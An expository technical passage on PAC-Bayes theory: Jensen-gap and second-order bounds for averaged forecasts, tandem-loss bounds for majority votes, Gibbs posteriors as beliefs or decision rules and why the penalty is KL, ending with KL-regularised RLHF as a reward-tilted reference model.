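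On all ten MNIST digits, a convolutional network trained this way had a test error of 1.8% and a calibrated bound of 20.3%. The bound is slightly lower than the 21.7% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained without training the prior on data, but theirs is a proven guarantee.

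## Average loss against the loss of the averaged prediction

Under log loss, a PAC-Bayes bound limits R(ρ), the average loss of predictors drawn one at a time from the posterior. A Bayesian forecaster averages the predictors' probabilities first and then issues a single forecast. The expected log loss of that forecast is

R_avg(ρ) = E[−ln E_ρ[p(y | x, θ)]].

Because −ln is convex, Jensen's inequality gives R_avg(ρ) ≤ R(ρ), and the difference between the two is the Jensen gap. Any upper bound on R(ρ) therefore also holds for the loss of the Bayesian forecast. Germain and colleagues point out that the same is true of any convex loss. For squared error, the gap equals the variance of the predictions under ρ. The gap can be large, in which case the posterior with the lowest average loss may give a poor averaged forecast.

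### A fair coin and two biased candidates

In Grünwald and van Ommen's example of a fair coin, the only two candidate models put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8. Each has an expected log loss of −½ ln 0.2 − ½ ln 0.8, or 0.916. Averaging the two predictions with equal weights gives a probability of 0.5, which has an expected log loss of 0.693, the lowest possible.

A prior with equal weights already makes this forecast, and Bayes' rule then moves away from it. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 candidate by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. If heads lead tails by D, the odds are 4^D, and the typical size of D grows like √n. The chance that one candidate is ahead by at least a million to one therefore rises from 37% after 100 tosses to 93% after 10,000. The leader may change, but the forecast is usually close to 0.2 or 0.8, with an expected loss close to 0.916.

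This follows from the objective nr(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π). The empirical risk r(ρ) is a weighted average of the candidates' losses, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the candidate with the smallest loss. The KL term penalises this concentration, but here it is at most ln 2, while the difference in total loss grows like √n.

A smaller λ helps only because the candidates are tied. If the true probability of heads is 0.55 and 5,500 of 10,000 tosses are heads, the odds are a million to one in favour of the 0.8 candidate even with λ = √n. That candidate has an expected loss of 0.847, whereas a mixture that gives it a weight of 0.58 has a loss of 0.688. SafeBayes does not solve this, since it is designed to concentrate on the best single model.

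### A bound that takes account of disagreement

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, analyses this failure in general. The Bayesian posterior minimises what he calls a first-order bound on R(ρ), and with enough data the posterior normally concentrates on the best single predictor. He proves that this is optimal for the averaged forecast if and only if no mixture beats that predictor. This condition can hold even when the model is wrong. For example, if the coin's true probability of heads were 0.9, every mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 would do worse than 0.8 alone.

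Masegosa's second-order bound subtracts part of the Jensen gap:

R_avg(ρ) ≤ R(ρ) − V(ρ), where V(ρ) = E[Var_ρ(p(y | x, θ)) / (2 max_θ p(y | x, θ)²)].

The proof expands the logarithm around the average probability. The first-order term averages to zero, and the second-order term is the squared deviation from that average, divided by twice the square of some probability between the predictor's and the average. The proof then replaces this unknown probability with the largest one any predictor gives, which makes the term smaller, so the inequality still holds. V(ρ) is zero when all predictors agree and grows as their probabilities for the observed outcome spread out.

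For an equal mixture of the two candidates and a fair coin, V is 0.09/(2 × 0.64), or 0.070. This lowers the bound from 0.916 to 0.846, closing about a third of the gap. A tighter version of the variance term, also in Masegosa's paper, lowers the bound to 0.786. Even the looser version changes which posterior minimises the bound. When the true probability is 0.55, minimising R(ρ) − V(ρ) gives the 0.8 candidate a weight of 0.75, and the resulting forecast has a loss of 0.708, compared with 0.847 from minimising R(ρ) alone.

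To turn this into a bound that uses data, Masegosa writes R(ρ) − V(ρ) as the average of a loss on pairs of predictors drawn independently from ρ. The usual proof then applies to pairs, whose KL divergence is 2KL(ρ‖π). With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

R_avg(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) − v(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ½ ln(1/δ) + ½Ψ₂]/λ.

Here v(ρ) is the sample version of V(ρ), and Ψ₂ is the pairwise counterpart of Ψ, the unknown term in bounds for unbounded losses. Ψ₂ does not depend on ρ, so a user can minimise the bound over ρ even though they cannot compute its value. Masegosa gives no such theorem for the tighter variance term.

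### Masegosa's experiments

Masegosa first fitted a straight line to 100 points, using a model that assumed noise with a standard deviation of 1 when the true value was 5. (The paper calls the 5 a variance, but its reported losses are consistent only with a standard deviation.) The test log loss was 13.1 with the exact Bayesian posterior, 10.6 with the second-order objective and 7.9 with the tighter version. The new posteriors spread the line's intercept over many values, which makes the averaged forecast wider. The best possible loss is 3.0, and a wide enough spread of intercepts could achieve it. The tighter version closed about half of the gap between the exact posterior's loss and this minimum.

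The next tests used a network with 20 hidden units and 10,000 points from noisy sine curves. The ensembles in the table are small sets of networks trained together with the variance term.

| Method | Test log loss, noise ten times too large for the model | Test log loss, two curves but a model of one | Test log loss, correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variational inference | 50.2 | 18.8 | 1.42 |
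| Second-order | 36.6 | 13.5 | 1.45 |
| Second-order, tighter | 25.2 | 8.9 | 1.44 |
| Ensemble, second-order | 39.0 | 13.3 | 2.51 |
| Ensemble, tighter | 15.9 | 4.0 | 2.56 |

Masegosa says that the new methods closely match the ordinary ones when the model is correct. That is true of the variational versions, but the ensembles had a clearly higher loss.

He then used images from Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and greyscale CIFAR-10. The tasks included classifying the image and predicting its lower half from its upper half. For predicting black-and-white pixels on CIFAR-10, the test loss per image was 297 with ordinary variational inference, 289 with the second-order objective and 279 with the tighter one. The loss was 306 for a single network and 253 for three networks trained together with the tighter term. The gains in classification were smaller. On Fashion-MNIST the variational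 losses were 0.360, 0.361 and 0.356, in the same order, and on CIFAR-10 no variational method beat a single network.

Masegosa started all members of an ensemble from the same weights and trained them on the same batches, so only the variance term could make them differ. But people usually train ensembles from different random weights, which already makes the members diverse, and Masegosa did not compare his method with such an ensemble.

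### Averaging several draws before taking the logarithm

Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020) approach R_avg(ρ) more directly in *PACᵐ-Bayes*. They draw m predictors from ρ, average the probabilities these assign to the observed outcome, and only then take the logarithm. With m = 1 this gives the ordinary average loss, and as m grows it falls towards the loss of the averaged prediction. For the fair coin and an equal mixture of the two candidates, the loss is 0.916 at m = 1, 0.805 at m = 2, 0.764 at m = 3 and 0.712 at m = 10. Implementing this can take as little as a one-line change to ordinary variational training code.

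The resulting PAC-Bayes bound adds KL(ρ‖π)/λ, a confidence term and an unknown term that does not depend on ρ. The unknown term can grow with m, so increasing m does not always improve the guarantee.

In a small example, the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, while the data come from two well-separated groups. With five observations, the KL divergence of the forecast from the truth was 9.6 bits for Bayesian inference and 0.38 bits for the new objective in the limit of large m. With unlimited data, the Bayesian figure would rise to 10.0 bits, because the posterior would lose the spread that had slightly improved the forecast.

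They also trained networks on 10,000 points in three regression tasks, each with a different false assumption. The table gives the KL divergence between the true distribution and the forecast.

| False assumption | Ordinary variational inference | Masegosa's tighter objective | Multi-sample objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise too small | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise equal everywhere | 20.3 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
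| One curve instead of two | 14.2 | 11.6 | 0.15 |

On the third task, replacing the normal posterior with a more flexible mixture of normals did not improve ordinary training, whose divergence stayed at 14.2. This is good evidence that the objective caused the failure, at least in problems designed to have a large Jensen gap. When Morningstar and colleagues predicted the lower halves of real images, their objective also did best, but the improvement levelled off or reversed once m approached the number of images in a training batch.

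In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) study the posterior that minimises λr_avg(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π), where r_avg(ρ) is the mean sample loss of the forecast averaged over ρ, measured by log loss or another score. They prove that if some mixture beats every single predictor, then for large enough samples this posterior predicts strictly better on average than the Gibbs posterior for the same score. If the model is correct, any disadvantage is at most of order (ln n)/√n. The theorem uses λ of order √n, and log loss needs extra conditions. In a test on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, the Bayesian intervals for redshift were too narrow at confidence levels above 90%, while the coverage of the new posterior's intervals was much closer to the stated level.

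The density of this posterior has no explicit formula, and there is no simple way to update it when a new observation arrives. McLatchie and colleagues compute the posterior with a set of interacting particles, which is slow and needs careful tuning. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation whose density can be evaluated at any point, so standard sampling methods can be used. *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (2026) treats the particle computation and the joint training of ensembles as instances of one optimisation problem.

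### Is the remedy a richer model?

A Bayesian can reply that Bayes' rule is sound and that the model should include mixtures if they predict better. For the coin, let w be the unknown probability that a toss follows the 0.8 candidate instead of the 0.2 one, and give w a uniform prior. The probability of heads is then 0.2 + 0.6w, and the model contains the truth at w = 0.5.

The reply works fully in this example. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the marginal likelihood favours the richer model by about a billion to one, so a Bayesian who compares the two models will discover the problem. If 55 of the 100 tosses are heads, the richer model gives a probability of 0.549 for heads on the next toss, and so does minimising nr_avg(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) with the original two candidates. The two agree because minimising that objective finds the most probable w under a prior density proportional to e^{−KL(ρ‖π)},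 so the predictive method implicitly fits the richer model.

The reply is harder to act on when the model is complicated. Morningstar and colleagues confirm that all the methods do well on the two-curve task once the likelihood has two components, but they note that mixtures are difficult to fit in general. McLatchie and colleagues point out that a mixture of M copies of a model has M times as many parameters and needs priors for M and for the weights. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) adds that a Bayesian who finds a mismatch between simulated and real data may get little guidance on how to improve the model. The predictive posterior is immediately available as a replacement, but the simulation check has the advantage of not requiring independent observations.

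A mixture that predicts well can also suggest a false explanation. McLatchie and colleagues fitted 5,988 golf putts with a logistic curve for the chance of success at each distance. Their posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which they interpret as possible evidence of two groups of golfers. But if each putt is a separate success or failure, with no record of who took it, the data show only the success rate at each distance. A single group whose success rate does not follow a logistic curve could fit them just as well. Similarly, an equal mixture of the 0.2 and 0.8 candidates describes the fair coin perfectly, although there is only one coin.

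The failure therefore comes from applying Bayes' rule to a model that leaves out useful mixtures. Enlarging the model is the better remedy when someone can say what is missing and fit the larger model, because this keeps ordinary updating and gives the parameters a clear meaning. For a large network used only for prediction, training the averaged forecast directly may be more practical.

### Majority votes

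Classification has a similar gap. A weighted majority vote can be wrong on an e-mail only if filters with at least half the weight are wrong. By Markov's inequality, the vote's error rate is at most 2R(ρ), where R(ρ) is now the average error rate of the filters. The bound needs the factor of two because 0-1 loss is not convex. For example, if filters with 51% of the weight all misclassify the same 10% of e-mails and the others make no errors, the average error rate is 5.1% and the vote's error rate is 10%.

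The vote can also be much more accurate than its members. If ten equally weighted filters each misclassify a different tenth of the e-mails, the average error is 10% but the vote makes no errors. Germain and colleagues note that the vote's error can be zero even when the average error is just below 50%.

*Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) uses the tandem loss, which is the probability that two filters drawn independently from ρ are both wrong on the same e-mail. If W is the total weight of the filters that are wrong on an e-mail, the tandem loss is the average of W² over e-mails. The vote fails only when W is at least ½, and then 4W² is at least 1, so the vote's error is at most four times the tandem loss. For the ten filters, this limits the error to 4%, compared with 20% from the factor-of-two bound.

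With two classes, the tandem loss equals R(ρ) minus half the probability that the two filters disagree. The new bound is therefore lower than 2R(ρ) whenever the filters disagree more often than they err on average. Disagreement can be measured on unlabelled e-mails. As with log loss, the data version applies PAC-Bayes to pairs. If t(ρ) is the tandem loss on the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ the vote's error is at most

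4[t(ρ) + (2KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/λ] / (1 − λ/(2n))

for every ρ and every λ between 0 and 2n.

Masegosa and colleagues tested the bounds on random forests, which combine decision trees by voting. They used 100 trees per forest and data sets of 3,000 to 70,000 points, and repeated each experiment 50 times. With equal weights, the tandem bound was the tightest on only 5 of 16 data sets, and the factor-of-two bound was usually tighter. One reason is that they estimated errors on examples left out of training, and fewer examples are left out for both trees in a pair than for a single tree.

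When they used the bounds to choose the weights, minimising the factor-of-two bound put nearly all the weight on a few of the best trees and considerably increased the test error on every data set. Minimising the tandem bound kept many trees in use, typically did not increase the error and sometimes reduced it. The factor-of-two bound often gave the better guarantee, but it was the worse training objective because it ignores how the trees' errors overlap.

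The tandem bound can still be loose. If many filters make independent errors at a rate of 30%, it bounds the vote's error at 36%, while the actual error approaches zero. The older C-bound also approaches zero in this case, but it is hard to estimate from data because its denominator contains quantities that must be estimated. *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) returned to the inequality behind the C-bound. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) combined that approach with sharper estimates, and its bounds were competitive with the tandem bound and sometimes tighter.

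## Whether a Gibbs posterior is a belief, and why the penalty is KL

In PAC-Bayes, a posterior is a distribution used to make predictions, and its weights need not express anyone's beliefs. Some statisticians make a stronger claim for the Gibbs posterior, that multiplying a prior by e^{−λr(θ)} is a rational way to revise beliefs even without a likelihood. If they are right, a weight of 0.88 on filter A is the probability that A is the better filter, and otherwise it is only how often to use A.

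### Updating beliefs with a loss

Suppose a doctor wants to know the median change in blood pressure after a treatment. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a model of the whole distribution of changes, even though the doctor wants only one number, and a wrong model can give a misleading answer. But for any distribution with a finite mean, the median is also the θ that minimises the expected value of |θ − x|, where x is the change in a random patient. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, argue that some rational way of revising the doctor's beliefs must exist even without such a model, because those beliefs concern a well-defined quantity and the data bear on it.

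They treat the choice of a posterior as a decision. Each candidate ρ has a cost, which is its average loss on the data plus a penalty for differing from the prior. To find the right penalty, they require that updating on two batches of data in turn give the same posterior as updating once on all the data. If ψ(ℓ, π) is the posterior from loss ℓ and prior π, this condition is

ψ(ℓ₂, ψ(ℓ₁, π)) = ψ(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂, π).

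The Gibbs posterior meets this requirement because e^{−ℓ₁} times e^{−ℓ₂} is e^{−(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)}, but the posteriors from most other penalties do not. Suppose filter C makes 20 more mistakes than filter A on 1,000 e-mails, ten in each half, and λ = 200, so λr is 4 higher for C. The table gives the posterior weight on A, given equal prior weights. The χ² divergence is the prior average of (ρ/π − 1)².

| Penalty | All 1,000 e-mails at once | Two batches of 500 |
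|---|---|---|
| KL(ρ‖π) | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| KL(π‖ρ) | 0.890 | 0.933 |
| χ²(ρ‖π) | 1.000 | 0.938 |

Under the χ² penalty, someone who sees all the e-mails at once permanently drops filter C, while someone who sees the same e-mails in two batches leaves it with a weight of 6%.

### Why batch coherence singles out KL

In *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference*, Nicholls, Lee and colleagues (2022) go through the proof for the f-divergences, a large family of penalties of the form E_π[f(ρ(θ)/π(θ))], where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives KL(ρ‖π).

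Two predictors are enough to rule out the others. Let p₀ be the prior weight of the first predictor. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero shows that its posterior weight p satisfies

(loss of the second) − (loss of the first) = f′(p/p₀) − f′((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

Call the right side G(p₀, p). Suppose the first batch moves the weight from p₀ to p₁ and the second moves it from p₁ to p₂. The loss differences add up, so batch coherence requires

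G(p₀, p₁) + G(p₁, p₂) = G(p₀, p₂).

When all three weights are tiny, the second term in each G is close to f′(1). With g(t) = f′(t) − f′(1), the condition becomes g(p₁/p₀) + g(p₂/p₁) = g(p₂/p₀). So g turns products into sums, and the only continuous functions that do this are multiples of the logarithm. Therefore f is a multiple of t ln t, plus a linear term that averages to zero, and the penalty is a multiple of KL. Coherence does not fix the multiple, so it cannot determine λ.

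Bissiri and colleagues also give an argument that does not start from a penalty. It adds four conditions to batch coherence:

- Excluding some values of θ before the update has the same effect as excluding them afterwards.
- A larger loss for some values of θ lowers their posterior probability.
- If every θ has the same loss, the posterior equals the prior.
- Adding a constant to all the losses changes nothing.

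For three possible values of θ, they prove that exponentiating the loss is the only rule that meets all five conditions.

### What coherence leaves open

Batch coherence is a weak test of whether something is a belief. Nicholls and colleagues prove that "cut" posteriors pass it, with a loss that depends on the current distribution as well as the data. Statisticians use cut posteriors when they trust one part of a model more than another. Suppose a reliable survey measures how common a virus is, and a doubtful model links the virus to cancer rates. The cut posterior uses only the survey to estimate how common the virus is, and uses the cancer data only for the remaining parameters. It therefore differs from the Bayesian posterior for the whole model, which also uses what the cancer data imply about the virus.

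The free weight on the loss is another difficulty. Bissiri and colleagues grouped 16 southern US states by their Republican vote in the 18 presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. Their loss measured squared differences within groups, and the posterior showed considerable uncertainty about whether Virginia and North Carolina belong together, which ordinary clustering doesn't measure. But the weight was 0.0036 or 0.0012, depending on a threshold in the calibration. Bissiri and colleagues describe it as quite stable, although tripling the weight changes the belief greatly, turning odds of 10 to 1 from the data into odds of 1,000 to 1.

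The same problem arises when the information is not data in the usual sense. In the 2013 preprint of their paper, Bissiri and colleagues consider an expert who declares that θ is close to 0, and propose the loss wθ². *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information* develops this idea to use word-of-mouth information. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.71 if w = 0.5 and 0.20 if w = 12. The expert's statement does not determine w. Choosing w amounts to treating the statement as a measurement of θ with value 0 and noise variance 1/(2w).

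Martin and Syring do not find coherence alone a compelling reason to use a Gibbs posterior. They consider it useful only if the conclusions drawn from it are reliable over repeated samples. Bissiri and colleagues, by contrast, argue that minimising an upper bound on risk, as in PAC-Bayes, does not justify calling the result an update of belief.

### Belief posteriors and decision posteriors

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, reply that the word "posterior" covers two different things. A belief posterior is what someone with a joint probability model of the data and the parameters believes after conditioning on the data. Leonard Savage and others derived such beliefs from consistent preferences among uncertain prospects. A decision posterior is a randomised rule that someone chooses after seeing the data, in order to do well on a stated loss without moving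 too far from a default. Both can be rational, but they support different conclusions:

| | Belief posterior | Decision posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Beliefs before the data | A default rule |
| Weight of 0.9 on a predictor | Betting odds of 9 to 1 | Use it nine times in ten |
| λ | Equal to n, given the likelihood | A choice that needs its own justification |
| Consistency over time | Plans made before the data remain the best ones | Two batches give the same result as one |

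Their main theorem gives the condition for a Gibbs posterior to be an ordinary Bayesian one. Let ℓ(θ; y) be the loss on an observation y, with weight λ/n. The Gibbs posterior equals the Bayesian posterior for some likelihood p, whatever the data, if and only if

ℓ(θ; y) = −(n/λ) ln p(y | θ) + c(y),

where c(y) does not depend on θ. In other words, the loss must be log loss, up to its scale and a term in the data alone. For the proof, suppose the two posteriors agree for every θ. Then p(y | θ) must equal e^{−(λ/n)ℓ(θ; y)} times a factor that is the same for every θ, and taking logarithms gives the formula.

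#### The normalisation test

The condition excludes many losses, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes must sum to one. McAlinn and Takanashi's test sums e^{−(λ/n)ℓ(θ; y)} over every possible y, or integrates if y is continuous. If the total is the same for every θ, dividing by it gives a likelihood.

The 0-1 loss passes because the total over two labels is always 1 + e^{−λ/n}. The doctor's loss |θ − x| also passes because its total is 2n/λ for every θ. The posterior for the median is therefore also the ordinary Bayesian posterior under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at θ and exponential tails.

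McAlinn and Takanashi's example of a loss that fails uses a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown standard deviation σ. Its negative log-likelihood for one observation is y²/(2σ²) + ln σ plus a constant. If the loss is only y²/(2σ²), with λ = n, then exp(−loss) integrates over y to σ√(2π), which depends on σ. Suppose there are ten observations whose squares average 1, and σ is either 1 or 3 with equal prior weights. Bayes' rule gives σ = 3 a probability of 0.1%, while the Gibbs posterior gives it a weight of 98.8%, because without the ln σ term a larger σ always has a smaller loss.

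McAlinn and Takanashi also state the converse, that a loss with unequal totals cannot come from a likelihood. This contradicts their own theorem, because the term c(y) can make the totals equal. Suppose the loss is 10 for blocking a genuine message and 1 for passing spam, and λ/n = 0.2. The total for an e-mail is then 1.14 if the filter blocks it and 1.82 if the filter passes it. Multiplying the terms for spam by 0.972 and those for genuine messages by 0.204 makes both totals equal to 1, so a likelihood exists. The posterior is therefore formally Bayesian, but its model is implausible, because it implies that 80% of the messages the correct filter passes are spam.

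No likelihood corresponds to the loss if one θ never has a larger loss than another and sometimes has a smaller one. The first θ would have to give some outcomes more probability than the second and no outcome less, which is impossible because each distribution's total probability is 1. The Gaussian example fails for this reason, as does the hinge loss used in support vector machines, a common type of classifier. Under the hinge loss, a score of 1 has a loss of 0 if the label is positive and 2 if it is negative, while a score of 2 has losses of 0 and 3.

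A Gibbs posterior can be a belief only if a matching likelihood exists and someone believes that likelihood. Martin and Syring estimate the smallest improvement that patients regard as worthwhile, using 0-1 loss to compare a cutoff with patients' own reports. They say that no plausible model has this loss as its negative log-likelihood. A matching likelihood exists, but it gives patients far from the cutoff the same error rate as patients close to it.

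### The normalising constant is not evidence

Under log loss with λ = n, the normalising constant Z is the probability of the data, and Bayesians use ratios of Z to compare models. For other losses, one line of algebra shows why McAlinn and Takanashi reject this use. For any c that does not depend on θ,

E_π[e^{−λ(r(θ) + c)}] = e^{−λc} Z_λ.

Adding a constant c to the loss multiplies Z_λ by e^{−λc} but leaves the Gibbs posterior unchanged, because the factor cancels when the posterior is normalised. With λ = 200 and c = 0.05, the factor is about 1/22,000. Programmers often subtract such a constant to keep numbers within a computer's range. If two analysts subtract different constants for the models they compare, they can get identical posteriors and predictions but reach opposite conclusions about which model has more evidence.

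If both models use the same loss with the same convention, c cancels in the ratio and the problem disappears. Comparing values of Z_λ then amounts to comparing PAC-Bayes bounds at the same λ, which is legitimate. Adding a fixed c to the loss raises the risk and the bound by the same amount. The ratio still does not measure how probable the data were under each model.

Subtracting each model's lowest loss also removes the ambiguity, but it discards how well each model can do, which is the most important information for the comparison. A class of filters whose best member has a 5% error rate and a class whose best member has a 25% error rate would both have a lowest loss of zero. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models by the accuracy of their forecasts instead, since the forecasts depend only on the posterior.

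### Why expected loss alone selects one predictor

If a decision posterior is a choice, we have to explain why anyone would choose a mixture. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected-utility theory, the value of a mixture is the weighted average of its members' values, so a mixture is never better than its best member. If filter A has an empirical risk of 5% and C has 6%, a mixture with weights 0.88 and 0.12 averages 5.12%, so someone who cares only about expected loss uses A alone. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that a Gibbs posterior requires preferences that are not linear in ρ, for example preferences that include a penalty for leaving the default.

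PAC-Bayes gives a practical reason for such a penalty. The bound on future errors is smaller for the mixture of A and C than for A alone, so a user can prefer the mixture without valuing randomness for its own sake.

Linearity also creates a problem for the argument that the Gibbs posterior is a belief. Bissiri and colleagues say that one distribution represents beliefs better than another if its average true risk is lower. Suppose someone is 60% sure that A has a risk of 5% and C has 6%, and 40% sure of the reverse. By that person's estimate, the expected risk is 5.48% with a weight of 0.6 on A and 5.40% with a weight of 1, so they do better under this standard by overstating their confidence. The KL penalty keeps the weight from reaching 1, but the posterior's confidence then depends on the size of the penalty, which the standard does not determine.

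### Unrelated problems should stay separate

McAlinn and Takanashi derive the KL penalty for decision posteriors from a condition they call separability. Suppose a company trains a spam filter and a system that sorts photographs. If the two tasks have independent priors and their losses add, solving them together should give the same posteriors as solving them separately.

For an f-divergence penalty, the minimiser is the prior times a function of u = c − λr(θ), where the constant c makes the weights sum to one. *Sum-of-Squares Relaxations for Information Theory and Variational Inference* (2022) lists these functions for several divergences. The function is e^u for KL(ρ‖π) and 1/(1 − u) for the reversed KL divergence. Losses add across separate problems and the weights of independent choices multiply, so the function must turn sums into products, which only an exponential does.

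McAlinn and Takanashi instead show that separability makes the penalty for a product of two distributions equal the sum of the separate penalties, and then state that KL(ρ‖π) is the only f-divergence with this property. That statement is wrong, because KL(π‖ρ) has it too, but KL(π‖ρ) fails separability itself. With two predictors, equal prior weights and a difference of 2 in λr, it gives the better predictor a weight of 0.81. Solving a second, unrelated problem of the same kind at the same time raises that weight to 0.84. Their conclusion therefore holds if separability applies to the posteriors as well as to the penalty.

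Additivity alone does not select KL, because some divergences outside the f-divergence family are also additive. One example is the Rényi divergence of order α, ln E_π[(ρ/π)^α]/(α − 1), which is additive for every α and approaches KL(ρ‖π) as α approaches 1. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions, every additive divergence is a weighted combination of Rényi divergences or a limit of such combinations. Another uniqueness result, in *Information Measures* (2014), is that KL is, up to a constant factor, the only f-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence, meaning that it measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent.

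Each result selects KL from a particular family by imposing a condition that may not suit the problem. McAlinn and Takanashi say that separability is not a reasonable requirement when a global constraint connects the parts of a problem, or when the data are dependent time series or network interactions. In those cases the KL penalty is a modelling choice.

### Bayes' rule as one optimisation problem among many

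*Generalized Variational Inference* (Jeremias Knoblauch, Jack Jewson and Theodoros Damoulas, 2019) takes this freedom further. It defines a posterior by three choices: a loss, a divergence from the prior, and a set of distributions to search. Bayes' rule results from choosing log loss, KL(ρ‖π) with λ = n, and the set of all distributions. Compared with Bayes' rule, ordinary variational inference restricts only the set, and a Gibbs posterior changes only the loss and its weight.

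On this view, a user can deal with each weakness of a Bayesian analysis separately. If the likelihood is doubtful, they can change the loss. If the prior is a rough default, they can choose a divergence that penalises departures from it less. If computation is too slow, they can search a smaller set of distributions. But changing the divergence usually means giving up batch coherence, which removes the main argument for calling the result a belief.

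Schmon, Cannon and Knoblauch (2020), in *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, change the loss for models that exist only as computer simulators. Users of such models usually accept a parameter value if its simulated data resemble the real data in a few summary statistics. Schmon and colleagues point out that this rule implies a model of measurement error that is almost certainly wrong, and they replace the rule with a loss that compares the simulated and real data directly. In an example with normally distributed data and a simulator with the wrong variance, two such losses gave more stable estimates with one simulation per step than the usual summary-based loss did with 64. This supports choosing the loss freely, at least in a simple problem, but does not test divergences other than KL.

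### Bounds with other divergences

A risk guarantee does not require the KL divergence either. The gap R(ρ) − r(ρ) is the prior average of ρ(θ)/π(θ) times R(θ) − r(θ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most

√(E_π[(ρ/π)²]) × √(E_π[(R − r)²]).

The first average is 1 + χ²(ρ‖π). The second does not depend on ρ, and its mean over samples is V/n, where V is the prior average of the variance of the loss. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

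R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √(V[1 + χ²(ρ‖π)]/(nδ)).

This belongs to the family of bounds that Alquier and Guedj proved for losses with finite moments. It is also a Rényi bound, because ln(1 + χ²) is the Rényi divergence of order 2. Using Hölder's inequality instead of Cauchy–Schwarz gives similar bounds for other orders above 1.

The posterior that minimises this bound has weights proportional to π(θ) max(0, c − r(θ)), where the cutoff c depends on the data. The weight falls linearly as the loss grows and is zero for losses above c. The bound requires only that the loss have finite variance, so it covers many heavy-tailed losses.

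When the KL bound applies, it is often much tighter. The table uses the 1,000 e-mails, with all the posterior weight on filter A and λ = 200 for the basic bound. V is 1/4, the largest possible value for 0-1 loss.

| Prior weight of A | δ | Basic KL bound | χ² bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.05 | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 11.3% | 75.7% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.05 | 15.9% | vacuous |

The χ² penalty grows with the square root of 1/π(A), whereas the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/π(A), so a poor prior increases the χ² penalty much more.

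Both divergences are infinite for a single predictor under a continuous prior, but the Wasserstein distance is not. W(ρ, π) is the smallest average distance that one has to move the prior's weight to turn it into the posterior. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that R(θ) − r(θ) changes by at most L for each unit of distance between predictors. Hoeffding's inequality limits the average gap under the prior, and moving the weight adds at most L times the distance moved. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

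R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + L W(ρ, π).

For a fixed L, the minimiser moves each predictor in the prior to the point where r plus L times the distance moved is smallest. If the prior is a single untrained network, the result can be a single trained network, penalised for its distance from the untrained one. L is difficult to determine because it depends on the unknown risk. If we know only that the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, L could be as large as 2K, and the penalty then does not shrink as the sample grows.

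Batch coherence fails here too. Suppose the penalty is 1 per unit of distance, and moving a predictor lowers its total loss on each of two batches by 0.6 per unit. Updating on both batches together moves the predictor, because the combined reduction of 1.2 per unit exceeds the penalty, but updating on them one at a time never moves it.

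## KL penalties in the fine-tuning of language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with a KL-regularised objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives response y to a particular prompt. Training aims to maximise

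E_p[reward(y)] − β KL(p‖p_ref),

averaged over prompts. A larger β makes the penalty heavier. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the model near the responses for which the reward model has training data, and near language of reasonable quality.

### The reward-tilted reference model

Dividing the objective by −β gives KL(p‖p_ref) − E_p[reward(y)]/β, which training should make as small as possible. This is the PAC-Bayes objective λr(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) with responses in place of predictors, the reference model in place of the prior, and −reward(y)/β in place of λr(θ). By the variational identity, the best p is therefore

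p*(y) = p_ref(y) e^{reward(y)/β} / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls this distribution a Gibbs posterior over outputs.

Suppose the reference model gives a common response with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1, and the common response has a reward of 0 and the rare one a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the rare response's probability by e², or 7.39, and leaves the other unchanged. Normalising gives the rare response a probability of 0.45. The objective is then 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the reference model and −0.15 for a model that always gives the rare response. The rare response's probability would be 0.12 at β = 5 and 0.9996 at β = 0.1. A response that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

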